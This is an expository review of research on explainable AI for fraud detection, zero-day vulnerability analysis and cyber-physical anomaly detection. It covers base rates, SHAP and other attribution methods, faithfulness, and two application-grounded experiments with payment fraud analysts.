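# Explaining AI decisions in fraud detection, zero-day vulnerability analysis and cyber-physical systems

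## What explanations of models are and who asks for them

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into methods and designs meant to help people understand why a model produced an output. A model here is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, and larger models contain too many learned numbers for anyone to read. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". Most researchers treat interpretability and explainability as the same thing. The paper also points out that many systems don't need it. A machine that sorts letters by postal code doesn't have to explain its decisions, because long use has shown that it works well and a misrouted letter does little harm. Explanations are needed when mistakes have serious consequences and the builders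 could not specify in advance everything the system had to get right.

A bank's fraud detection model gives a high risk score to a €900 card payment at an electronics shop abroad, and the bank blocks it. The buyer may be a thief or the cardholder on holiday.

In software security, a model reads the source code of a program that opens image files and marks one function as unsafe, because a malformed image could make the program overwrite memory it should not touch. If the developers do not know of the flaw, it is called a zero-day vulnerability, because they have had zero days to write a patch.

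The third setting is the cyber-physical system, in which software senses and controls a physical process, as in a waterworks, a chemical plant or a self-driving car. A plant's industrial control system consists of its sensors, actuators (such as pumps and valves) and controllers. An operator may add an anomaly detector, a model that learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm when observations depart from it. Suppose it raises an alarm because the readings show the level in a tank still rising while the inlet valve is shut. The valve may leak, the sensor may have failed, an intruder may be feeding in false readings, or the plant may be in a harmless state that was missing from the training data.

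### Why alerts need checking

Someone has to decide whether to believe each of these outputs, and when what the model looks for is rare, most alerts can be false even if the model is good. For example, if 0.1% of a million payments are fraudulent, there are 1,000 fraudulent payments and 999,000 honest ones. A model that catches 90% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones produces 900 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve is correct.

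The share of cases that really are fraud, flaws or attacks before any model looks at them is the base rate, and people tend to neglect it when they judge an alarm. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false-alarm rate, more than the share of attacks caught, limits what a detector of computer break-ins can do. Real payment data are harsher than the example. The trade publication The Paypers reported, from European supervisors' figures for the first half of 2023, that fraud made up 0.015% of card transactions by number. With that base rate and the same model, one alert in 75 would be real. (Figures by value measure something else: the EBA (2025), the European Union's banking authority, put fraud at about 0.002% of the value of all payments in 2024, or €4.2 billion.)

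A usable system therefore needs a false-alarm rate far below 1%. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a card-fraud model at a European retail bank that scores about 4.2 million payments a day, 0.08% of them fraudulent. In testing, the model caught 83% of the frauds, and 71% of its flags were correct. If those figures carry over to live traffic, the bank catches about 2,800 frauds a day and wrongly flags only one honest payment in 3,700, which is still about 1,100 payments a day.

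### Reasons for an output and evidence that it is right

People use "explanation" to mean two different things. A model explanation is an account of why the model gave an output, and it can be entirely accurate even when the output is wrong. Evidence for the finding is material that lets someone check whether the output is true. Suppose the bank's software lists "new device" and "foreign shop" as the main reasons for a high fraud score. Those factors may have produced the score even though the real cardholder is making the purchase. A call in which the cardholder confirms the purchase shows that it is legitimate, but not how the model produced the score. In software, the equivalent evidence is a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw when someone runs the program on it. In a plant, it may be a reading from a second gauge on the same tank.

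Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, a paper written with Daniel Weld, built a theory on this difference. Imagine a program that judges whether a maze has a way through. If it outputs a bare "yes", a person can only trust it or solve the maze from scratch. If it also draws the path, the person follows the line with a finger and knows. The check works in one direction only, since a drawn path that runs into a wall does not prove that no other path exists. (A failed proof of concept likewise does not prove the code safe.)

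Fok argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. The paper lists 29 earlier experiments and records whether people given the AI's explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. They did in all five experiments where the explanation let them verify the answer, which were the maze and four question-answering tasks. They did not in 21 of the other 24, including one on fraud detection. In the remaining three they did, but the AI's answer and stated confidence brought the same gain without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but five successes are few, and Fok sorted the experiments after their results were published, which could have affected how strictly "verify" was interpreted. The pattern is also a warning for fraud work, because a list of the most influential inputs does not let people verify the answer the way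 a path drawn through a maze does, and often nothing in the payment record would.

### Who asks, and for what

Whether a person needs the model's reasons, evidence for the finding, or both depends on what that person has to do next.

| Who asks | What they need to find out |
|---|---|
| Analyst or plant operator | Whether to act on this alert, and what to look at next |
| Person flagged | What the decision rested on, and which part of it to contest |
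| Maintainer or engineer | What to fix, whether in the program, the plant or the model |
| Auditor or court | Whether the process behind the decision was sound |

In the bank that Mestre and colleagues described, several of these people deal with the same blocked payment. The compliance officer wants a tamper-evident log that can be used to reconstruct the decision months later. The fraud analyst wants to know quickly whether to override the block, and the phone agent needs a sentence that a cardholder will understand. The data scientist is less interested in this payment than in whether the model keeps flagging honest customers of one kind of shop.

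In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) named three aims for explaining a decision to the person flagged: to help them understand why it was made, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what would have to change for a better result next time. They argued that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal workings.

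*A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022) considers explanations from the engineer's side. It describes a technician who looks after thousands of networked devices, some of which are faulty at any given time. An anomaly score alone for a ventilation unit gives the technician little help in choosing a repair. An explanation that points to the airflow reading is more helpful, but the reading is only a symptom, and the technician still has to diagnose the fault from knowledge of how such units break.

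These people also differ in how much time they can spend on an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that someone running a plant must grasp one quickly, while someone looking for discrimination may gladly spend hours on it. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed explainable machine learning in computer security in *SoK* and found several papers that did not distinguish a model's users from its designers, or did not specify any audience at all. They counted adversaries as a third audience, because attackers can exploit and manipulate explanations.

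### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

Most techniques in this literature are post-hoc, meaning that software computes the explanation after the fact, for a model too complex to read directly. The most common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input (or "feature") a number for its share of the output. In *Explainable AI in Insider Financial Fraud Detection Models*, Ofori, Brown-Acquaye and colleagues reviewed 107 studies of explainable fraud detection and found the attribution method SHAP in 34, well ahead of any other method.

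SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Suppose a fraud model uses two features: A, the payment comes from a new device, and B, the shop is abroad. The score is 10 with neither feature known, 30 with only A, 20 with only B, and 70 with both. Together, the features raise the score by 60. To divide that rise between them, the Shapley rule adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in score from adding each one.

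| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| B first, then A | 70 − 20 = 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

The shares, 35 and 25, sum to the rise of 60. For any number of features the rule is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* runs over every group of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are known. The bracket at the end is the change in the score when feature *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two features, this fraction is always one half.

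A alone adds 20 and B alone adds 10. The other 30 of the total rise of 60 appears only when both are present, and the rule splits it equally between them. If the cardholder proves that the device was not new, the score falls by 50, from 70 to 20, rather than by A's share of 35. An attribution divides the score among the features, and a person who wants to know what would happen without a feature needs a different calculation.

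Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They argued for it by setting three conditions for explanations that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up: the numbers must sum to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Only the Shapley values meet all three conditions.

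Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a set of reference cases and averages the results. The starting score, the 10 in the example, is the model's average output over those cases, so the explanation depends on which cases are chosen. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) explained one card payment twice, using only honest payments as reference cases and then only fraudulent ones. The ranking of features stayed fairly stable for simple models but was more sensitive to the choice for more complex ones, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees. They found no obvious reference point for fraud.

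The other difficulty is computing time. The number of groups doubles with each feature, and the bank model of Mestre and colleagues has 87 features. Software therefore samples the groups or uses the structure of a particular kind of model. Psychoula and colleagues needed two minutes to explain a single output of a tree-based model with a general form of SHAP and 600 reference cases. Mestre and colleagues report that a version made for tree-based models takes under 50 milliseconds, which is within the 200 milliseconds their bank allows for the whole decision.

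### Other ways to explain an output

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour near one case. The software makes many altered copies of the case by removing parts of it, such as words from a text. It runs the complex model on every copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a weighted sum with a small, fixed number of terms to the results. The weights in that sum are the explanation. For a model that predicts flu, they might show sneezing and headache counting towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counting against it. Ribeiro and colleagues also examined a classifier that told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", which is a useful finding for an engineer.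 Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the complex model is highly non-linear even close to the case, no weighted sum describes it well. LEMNA, a variant for security applications, uses a non-linear fit instead.

Gradient methods look inside a neural network and measure how much its output would change if one input changed very slightly. The gradient alone can mislead, because a score that has reached its maximum stops changing, and the input that raised it gets a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The software moves in small steps from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input and adds up the gradients along the way, so that the inputs' contributions sum to the difference between the two outputs. Someone has to choose the baseline. For machines, Sipple and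 Youssef used the nearest example of normal operation, since a unit that is heating should not be compared with one that is cooling. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT instead pass the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the inputs.

Carefully designed methods can explain the same result differently. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs are 0 in the baseline, and they are 1 and 3 in the case to explain. Integrated gradients attributes the whole result to the first input, while the Shapley rule attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

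Some models compute numbers as they run that researchers present as explanations. Many neural networks compute attention weights, which set how strongly each part of the input feeds into the next step, and Ofori and colleagues counted 16 fraud studies that used them. An autoencoder, a common type of anomaly detector, learns to reproduce normal data. Its reconstruction error is the difference between the input and its reproduction, and researchers can break this error down by sensor to show which readings depart from normal.

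A counterfactual explanation states what would have needed to be different for the decision to change. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they had earned £45,000. Mestre and colleagues explained a blocked card payment by stating that it would have gone through if it had been under £120 and the shop had been in the cardholder's registered country. The aim is usually to find the smallest change that flips the result, but there may be several such changes. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving a varied set, with attention to what the person can alter. A counterfactual describes the model's behaviour, so the loan example does not show that income causes repayment. Ofori and colleagues found that counterfactuals are underused in fraud research, which is odd given how directly they serve the person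 flagged.

The alternative to all of these is a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules, a small decision tree or a points table. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that high-stakes decisions should use only such models where possible, and that the supposed loss of accuracy is largely a myth for data in neat columns with meaningful labels. Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a released person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, yet a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicted equally well. The card-fraud comparison by Psychoula and colleagues gave more mixed results. On a measure that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of frauds caught, where 1 is perfect, logistic regression (a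 weighted sum) scored 0.55, a single decision tree 0.75 and the best collection of trees 0.79. The single tree came close, but a tree is readable only while it is small. The result does not refute Rudin, because the comparison used just 24 of the 433 available features and skipped the rounds of refinement that she considers essential.

### Faithfulness and how researchers test explanations

Rudin also argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, meaning that it cannot fully match what the model computes. If it did, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model produces them. For example, age and criminal record correlate with race in American arrest data, so a stand-in model that uses race could imitate a score that doesn't. A defendant who relied on that explanation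 would wrongly contest the score for using race.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They wrote that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome for a judge who takes it for the model's real reasoning. They doubted that asking people could measure faithfulness, since anyone who could see that an explanation matches the model would not need the explanation. One mechanical test is to delete the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. They also objected to designers labelling their own models "inherently interpretable". Attention weights were once given that label, but later experiments cast doubt on whether they reflect how a model reaches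 its output. Since some mismatch between explanation and model is unavoidable, they proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, judged for a particular model and task.

Fok took nearly the opposite view and called faithfulness largely irrelevant to decision-making, where an explanation matters only if it helps a person check the answer. The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different users. An analyst with a thousand alerts to clear can use any pointer that leads quickly to evidence, but an auditor checking whether a model relied on nationality needs an explanation that matches the model.

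Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three levels at which researchers can evaluate explanations:

- **Functionally-grounded** evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a stand-in for quality, such as how few features the explanation contains.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation puts real people, often without special training, on a simplified task. They might see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output.
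- **Application-grounded** evaluation has real users do their real task, such as fraud analysts deciding on real payments. The measure is whether they do it better.

The last of these is the most expensive and gives the strongest evidence, because it tests what the system was built to do. Results from the cheaper levels are sound only if they also hold at this level, and Doshi-Velez and Kim listed that link as an open problem.

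Few researchers test explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned some form of human testing in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had carried it out. The search missed studies that used other terms for their participants, so the true share is surely higher, but even a tenfold error would bring it only to 7%. In security, Nadeem and colleagues chose and read the papers themselves and found user studies in 14%. Not all of the 128 tests were strong. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, many recruited college students instead of the intended experts, and many only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable.

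## Payment fraud analysts given explanations of a risk score

Two experiments with payment fraud analysts are among the few application-grounded tests of explanations. In both, professionals reviewed real orders from an online retailer with help from the risk model the retailer was using at the time. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes the first experiment, which took place at Feedzai, a Portuguese company that sells fraud detection software. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the second, a collaboration between Feedzai and Carnegie Mellon University that used the same three analysts but a different design. The second paper's final version appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2024. The orders date from autumn 2019, so the results are old for this field,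 but no later study appears to have repeated the test with fraud analysts.

### The review band and the screen

The retailer's model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It gave each order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The software approved orders that scored under 500, which were 82.1% of the total, and rejected those above 617, another 3.2%. Analysts reviewed the orders in between, the "review band", along with some that the retailer's own rules picked out. The model's predictions are least certain in this band, so the analysts saw few easy cases.

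The analysts' screen showed the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the buyer's device and approximate location, and the history of the card or account. In live work, an analyst can approve the order, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer.

In the explanation arms, a panel listed the six features that contributed most to the score. Each line gave a feature in plain language with its value, in red if it pushed the score towards fraud and in green if it pushed the other way. Both experiments compared the fast version of SHAP for tree models with LIME and TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each tree and credits each feature with the change in the prediction at the splits that use it. The panel looked the same for all three methods.

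The explanation methods often gave different reasons for the same score. Jesus and colleagues found that SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their listed features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME used just 34 of the model's 111 features, and one of them appeared in almost 90% of its explanations, so analysts couldn't use that feature to tell those orders apart.

### The first experiment

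Jesus and colleagues added information in stages to isolate the effect of each addition. The analysts first reviewed 200 orders with only the transaction data, then 200 with the model's score as well, then 300 for each kind of explanation, shown alongside the data and score. They could approve or decline an order but not escalate it. Half the orders were fraudulent by design, so random guessing would have given 50% accuracy.

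| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest orders declined | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

Analysts shown the risk score did about as well as a coin flip. Adding explanations appeared to recover most, but not all, of the performance lost by showing the score, and the analysts still worked faster than with data alone.

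Only some of these differences are statistically significant, even at the lenient 90% confidence level that Jesus and colleagues chose. The fall in accuracy from 62.0% to 51.0% was significant (p = 0.08), as were the time savings in all four other arms compared with data alone. The partial recovery with explanations was not significant, nor was any difference in accuracy between the three methods.

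The fall in accuracy is probably smaller than the eleven points shown in the table. The three error figures in each row imply that fraud made up about 46% of the data-only sample and 53% of the score sample. These analysts approved most orders, so a sample with more fraud lowers their accuracy whatever the screen shows. If both samples had been half fraud, the same error rates would give accuracies of 60% and 53%, a gap of seven points.

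The score also seemed to make the analysts agree less with each other. On the orders all three reviewed, their agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would produce) dropped from 0.41 to −0.02 when they saw the score. When they also saw explanations, it was 0.15 with SHAP, 0.30 with TreeInterpreter and 0.53 with LIME. These shared orders made up only about an eighth of each sample, and Jesus and colleagues suspect that the small number exaggerated the drop.

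### The second experiment and its placebos

Amarasinghe and colleagues used the same retailer, model, analysts and three explanation methods, but made the rest of the experiment more like live work. Fraud made up 15% of the orders, as it does in the actual review band. Each arm had 500 orders, and the analysts could escalate orders.

They also added two placebo arms. One panel listed six features picked at random from the model's inputs. The other listed facts with no bearing on fraud, such as the seconds on the order's timestamp or whether the price contained a 4, and coloured them red or green at random. They needed placebos because a panel of reasons might make people slow down and think, whatever it contains. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses an experiment in which people judged whether texts were deceptive, and finds that even words highlighted at random reliably improved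 their decisions. Without a placebo arm, researchers would have credited such a gain to the explanation method.

| Shown to the analysts | Percent Dollar Regret | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest orders declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
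| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

(Percent Dollar Regret measures the money lost through wrong decisions, so lower is better.)

This time the score helped. It cut the average decision time from 79 to 51 seconds, raised accuracy by almost six points and more than halved escalations, and all three differences were statistically significant. Adding explanations did not improve any measure of correctness over the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts, by 16 and 14 seconds, while LIME's 6-second slowdown was not significant. The placebos led to much the same decisions as the real explanations, so the benefit that *Explanations are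 a Means to an End* (2025) reports for random highlighting did not appear here.

The average times include ten minutes that Amarasinghe and colleagues added for each escalated order to cover the senior colleague's work. This addition raises the average by about 35 seconds when analysts had only the data and by 13 seconds when they had the score. Without it, the score reduced the analysts' own time only from about 44 to 38 seconds per order, so most of the reduction in the average came from escalating fewer orders. With a real explanation on the screen, their own time was 42 to 49 seconds.

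The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with an explanation added, which looks worse for explanations than the summary "no improvement" suggests. The difference was not significant, but each arm contained only about 75 frauds, so the gap was about seven or eight orders. The experiment was too small to rule out that the explanations made the analysts miss more fraud.

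### What a wrong decision costs

Accuracy treats a $20 order like a $2,000 one, and a lost customer like a successful theft. It also rewards doing nothing: when 15% of orders are fraudulent, an analyst who approves everything is 85% accurate, which beats every arm in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore devised Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), the share of the possible revenue from the reviewed orders that wrong decisions lose:

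$$\text{PDR} = \frac{(\beta + \delta\lambda)\,V_{\text{declined}} + \alpha\,V_{\text{missed}}}{(1+\lambda)\,V_{\text{honest}}}$$

*V*<sub>honest</sub> is the dollar value of all honest orders, *V*<sub>declined</sub> the value of those that the analyst wrongly declined, and *V*<sub>missed</sub> the value of the frauds that the analyst let through. The other symbols are estimates for this retailer:

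- λ = 3: a customer's future purchases are worth three times the present order.
- β = 0.5: a wrongly declined customer abandons the purchase half the time, and otherwise pays some other way.
- δ = 0.1: one such customer in ten never comes back.
- α = 3: a missed fraud costs three times the order's value, counting the lost goods, the card companies' charges and the further fraud that a lax shop attracts.

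A wrongly declined order therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 of its value. The paper prints α as −3, but its appendix describes a penalty of three times the order's value. The formula adds up losses, so α has to be positive; otherwise, missing a fraud would lower the regret.

In a hypothetical set of twenty $100 orders, 17 are honest and three are fraudulent. The possible revenue is 17 × $100 × 4 = $6,800. An analyst who declines two honest orders and misses one fraud loses 2 × $80 + $300 = $460, a PDR of 6.8%. An analyst who approves all twenty loses 3 × $300 = $900, a PDR of 13.2%. Both made three mistakes and are 85% accurate, but the second lost about twice as much money.

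With the score, the analysts wrongly declined fewer orders but caught the same share of the fraud. This raised their accuracy but changed PDR little, because a missed fraud costs almost as much as four wrongly declined orders of the same size.

Some of these weights are little more than educated guesses, so Amarasinghe and colleagues recalculated PDR with the cost of a missed fraud ranging from one to six times the order's value and a customer's future worth from zero to five times. No combination produced a significant difference between any two arms. They kept the assumption that the senior colleague always decides correctly, under which an analyst who escalated every order would have no regret but take more than ten minutes per order. PDR is therefore only meaningful alongside decision time.

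### Why the two experiments disagree

Neither experiment has shown that adding an explanation to a risk score makes analysts' decisions more accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusions "drastically different" from those of the first experiment, but the two experiments' findings on explanations are closer than that suggests. They write that the earlier study, by Jesus and colleagues, found that explanations improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but that study reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

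Much of the remaining contrast comes from the share of fraud in the sample. If the error rates of the first experiment applied to a sample with 15% fraud, accuracy with data alone would be 77%, close to the 76.6% in the second experiment, and accuracy in the three explanation arms would be between 78% and 81%. Data alone, the best condition in the first experiment, would then be the second worst. This is because people who approve most orders are much more accurate when few orders are fraudulent than when half are.

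The calculation assumes that analysts make the same errors whatever the share of fraud, which is doubtful. An analyst used to seeing fraud in about one order in seven will expect a borderline order to be legitimate, and will be wrong unusually often if half of such orders are fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that this hurt performance in the first experiment.

The base rate does not explain why the score's effect differed between the two experiments. Even with 15% fraud, the first experiment's error rates would give 72% accuracy with the score, which is lower than with data alone. The second experiment found 82% accuracy with the score. Chance is a plausible explanation. The first result is based on about 200 orders per arm and has a p-value of 0.08 before adjusting for the uneven samples, so the second result deserves more weight.

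### Confidence without better decisions

After each decision in the second experiment, the analysts rated how sure they were. They gave the top rating to 12% of decisions with data alone and 24% with the score. With explanations, they gave it to 27% for SHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME, and the last two were significantly higher than with the score alone. They rated the information on the screen as high quality 54% of the time with the score alone and 68% with LIME. They escalated about as many orders with explanations as without them, and their decisions were no more correct.

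The placebos had the opposite effect. The analysts noticed that something was wrong with those panels, and their confidence fell back to about what it had been with the score alone. They rated the information lower than when they had only the raw data, even though the panels still included the data and the score. Yet they performed about the same and did not escalate more. If a bank chose an explanation method by asking its analysts which one they liked, it would learn whether the explanations looked sensible to them, but little about whether the method saved money.

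Ratings may not be stable. In the first experiment, the analysts rated LIME significantly below the other two methods for helping them decide faster. In the second, the same analysts were most confident with LIME. They were answering different questions, so the ratings don't directly contradict each other, but they are a poor basis for choosing a method.

The study's design limits what these results can show. The participating organisation had only three analysts available for this work, so Amarasinghe and colleagues could randomly assign orders but not people. The stages also followed a fixed sequence: data, then score, then explanations, with SHAP first and the placebos last. Practice tends to make people faster, so it may explain part of the time saved with the score. The slowdown with explanations is more convincing because it happened later, when practice should have helped. Practice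 could also raise confidence, but that would not explain why confidence dropped for the placebos at the end.

The analysts spent little time with each kind of explanation and, unlike in live work, got no feedback on their mistakes. Over several months, they might have learned to use the explanations better, or they might equally have learned to ignore them. Analysts decided faster with random features than with SHAP, which Amarasinghe and colleagues interpret as analysts learning to ignore the explanations.

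### What the analysts asked for

In interviews afterwards, the three analysts said they had used the panel differently. One used it to find parts of the data that deserved a closer look. Another ignored the explanations when they made no sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read the explanations carefully, double-checked them, and expected to work faster only as trust grew.

Their requests were practical:

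- They wanted reasons that they could easily verify against other data about the order.
- They wanted to know whether a reason agreed with how they or their team usually decided, and how accurate such explanations had been on earlier orders.
- One asked for all the important points in a single window, because scrolling through the full record took time.

The first request is close to Fok's argument that an explanation helps when it lets a person check the answer. Analysts in other fields also check for themselves. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) used eye-tracking and interviews to study crime analysts working with an AI tool that gave feature-based explanations. The analysts frequently checked the tool's suggestions against the behavioural comparisons they had always used, and the study recommends building those comparisons into the tool.

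### Whether the explanations held anything to use

Perhaps the analysts failed to use information in the explanations. Or the explanations, which software had computed from the score and the order data, may have added nothing useful to them. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) investigated this with simulated users in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) had proposed this technique for screening explanation methods before an expensive study with people. It involves training a model on exactly the information that a participant would see and measuring how well the model does the participant's task.

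Martin and colleagues trained a random forest for each explanation method on 1,000 orders, using the order data, the score and the explanation as inputs. They tested each forest on the 500 orders that the analysts had reviewed in that method's arm. PDR was 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with SHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% with no explanation. The margins of error overlapped, so no method beat the score alone in the simulation, matching the analysts' results.

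That agreement provides only limited support, because an insensitive test would also show no difference, and the margin for the no-explanation case ranged from 4.7% to 12.7%. On single orders, the simulated analysts predicted the real analysts' decisions no better than the fraud model's own score did. Martin and colleagues recommend using the technique to choose what to test, but say that it cannot replace a study with people.

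The analysts' higher regret with LIME in the second experiment may be due to the orders they were given. When the fraud model decided alone, its PDR was 16.4% on the orders in the LIME arm and 10.2% on those in the TreeInterpreter arm. The LIME orders seem to have been harder to judge or more expensive to get wrong.

Martin and colleagues then removed the order data, so the simulated analysts had only the score and the six listed features. With TreeInterpreter, PDR barely changed (7.2% against 7.1%). With SHAP it rose from 8.1% to 9.7%, and with LIME it rose significantly, from 10.3% to 15.2%. An explanation might therefore save time by replacing most of the record, whereas both experiments had added it to an already full screen. Nobody has tried this with real analysts, and it calls for caution because an analyst who sees only what the model relied on cannot notice what it missed.

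A more basic problem is that false alarms get high scores for reasons that look like fraud. *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate* compared explanations of real frauds and false alarms on a public set of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent, with models set to flag at most 1% of honest payments. Only 19% of the most precise model's alerts were real frauds. The three largest SHAP values made up about 54% of the total attribution for real frauds and 55% for false alarms, so this share doesn't help an analyst tell them apart. But the share measures only how concentrated an explanation is, and equally concentrated explanations can involve quite different features.

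An earlier experiment with students had a similar result. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) studied whether SHAP helps people judge alerts such as those for fraud, but used simpler tasks. In the first, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model was right that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw each case without SHAP values and then again with them, and their accuracy went from 59% to 61%. A further test showed that any real difference was probably under five percentage points.

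A second task, which used school grades and had 57 participants, showed no significant benefit either. The SHAP values did change what people thought about. In one case, 2 of the 20 participants without SHAP mentioned the pupil's absences, compared with 11 of the 29 with SHAP. Apart from the facts of the case, participants in the first task relied most on the model's confidence score. This worried Weerts and colleagues, because such scores often don't match how often the model is correct.

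### Explanations written by language models

Recent research on explaining fraud scores still relies heavily on datasets. de Lima and Pisani (2026), in *Evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence techniques*, compared SHAP and LIME on three sets of card payments without involving analysts, and warned that the raw SHAP and LIME values may not be enough for decision-makers. *Explainable and Adaptive Machine Learning for Fraud Risk Detection* (2026) applies SHAP to simulated transactions and also defers validating its usefulness to investigators.

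A newer approach uses a language model to turn the attributions into prose. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. A classifier scores each customer on 280 features. SHAP picks out the ten that contributed most, and a language model on the bank's own hardware writes them up as red flags with reasons. The analysts had first received SHAP charts, which took a long time to interpret and required them to know how the bank defined each feature. They could now read about a spike in incoming money compared with the account's longer-term baseline, instead of seeing a coded ratio with a SHAP value of +0.34.

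The three analysts at OCBC said the texts reduced their effort and drew their attention to warning signs they did not usually monitor. During one month of live use, they confirmed 89% of alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the bank's older rules, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302.

Those gains can't be credited to the texts, because the bank replaced its rules with a classifier at the same time and no analyst worked without the explanations. The texts could also have affected the 89%, because the analysts read them before confirming the alerts, and a persuasive text could raise the share of confirmations whether or not it was right. The favourable comments from three analysts are weak evidence that the texts helped, since explanations in the second payment experiment raised confidence without improving decisions.

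The explanations can also be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues had evaluators rate the factual accuracy of explanations that three language models wrote for 20 alerts, with a top score of 5. The model that the bank chose averaged 4.20, and the other two averaged 3.65 and 2.55. The most common errors across all three were exaggerating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio between incoming and outgoing money. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the evaluation did not cover false alarms, where a fluent explanation of why a customer looks guilty could do the most harm.

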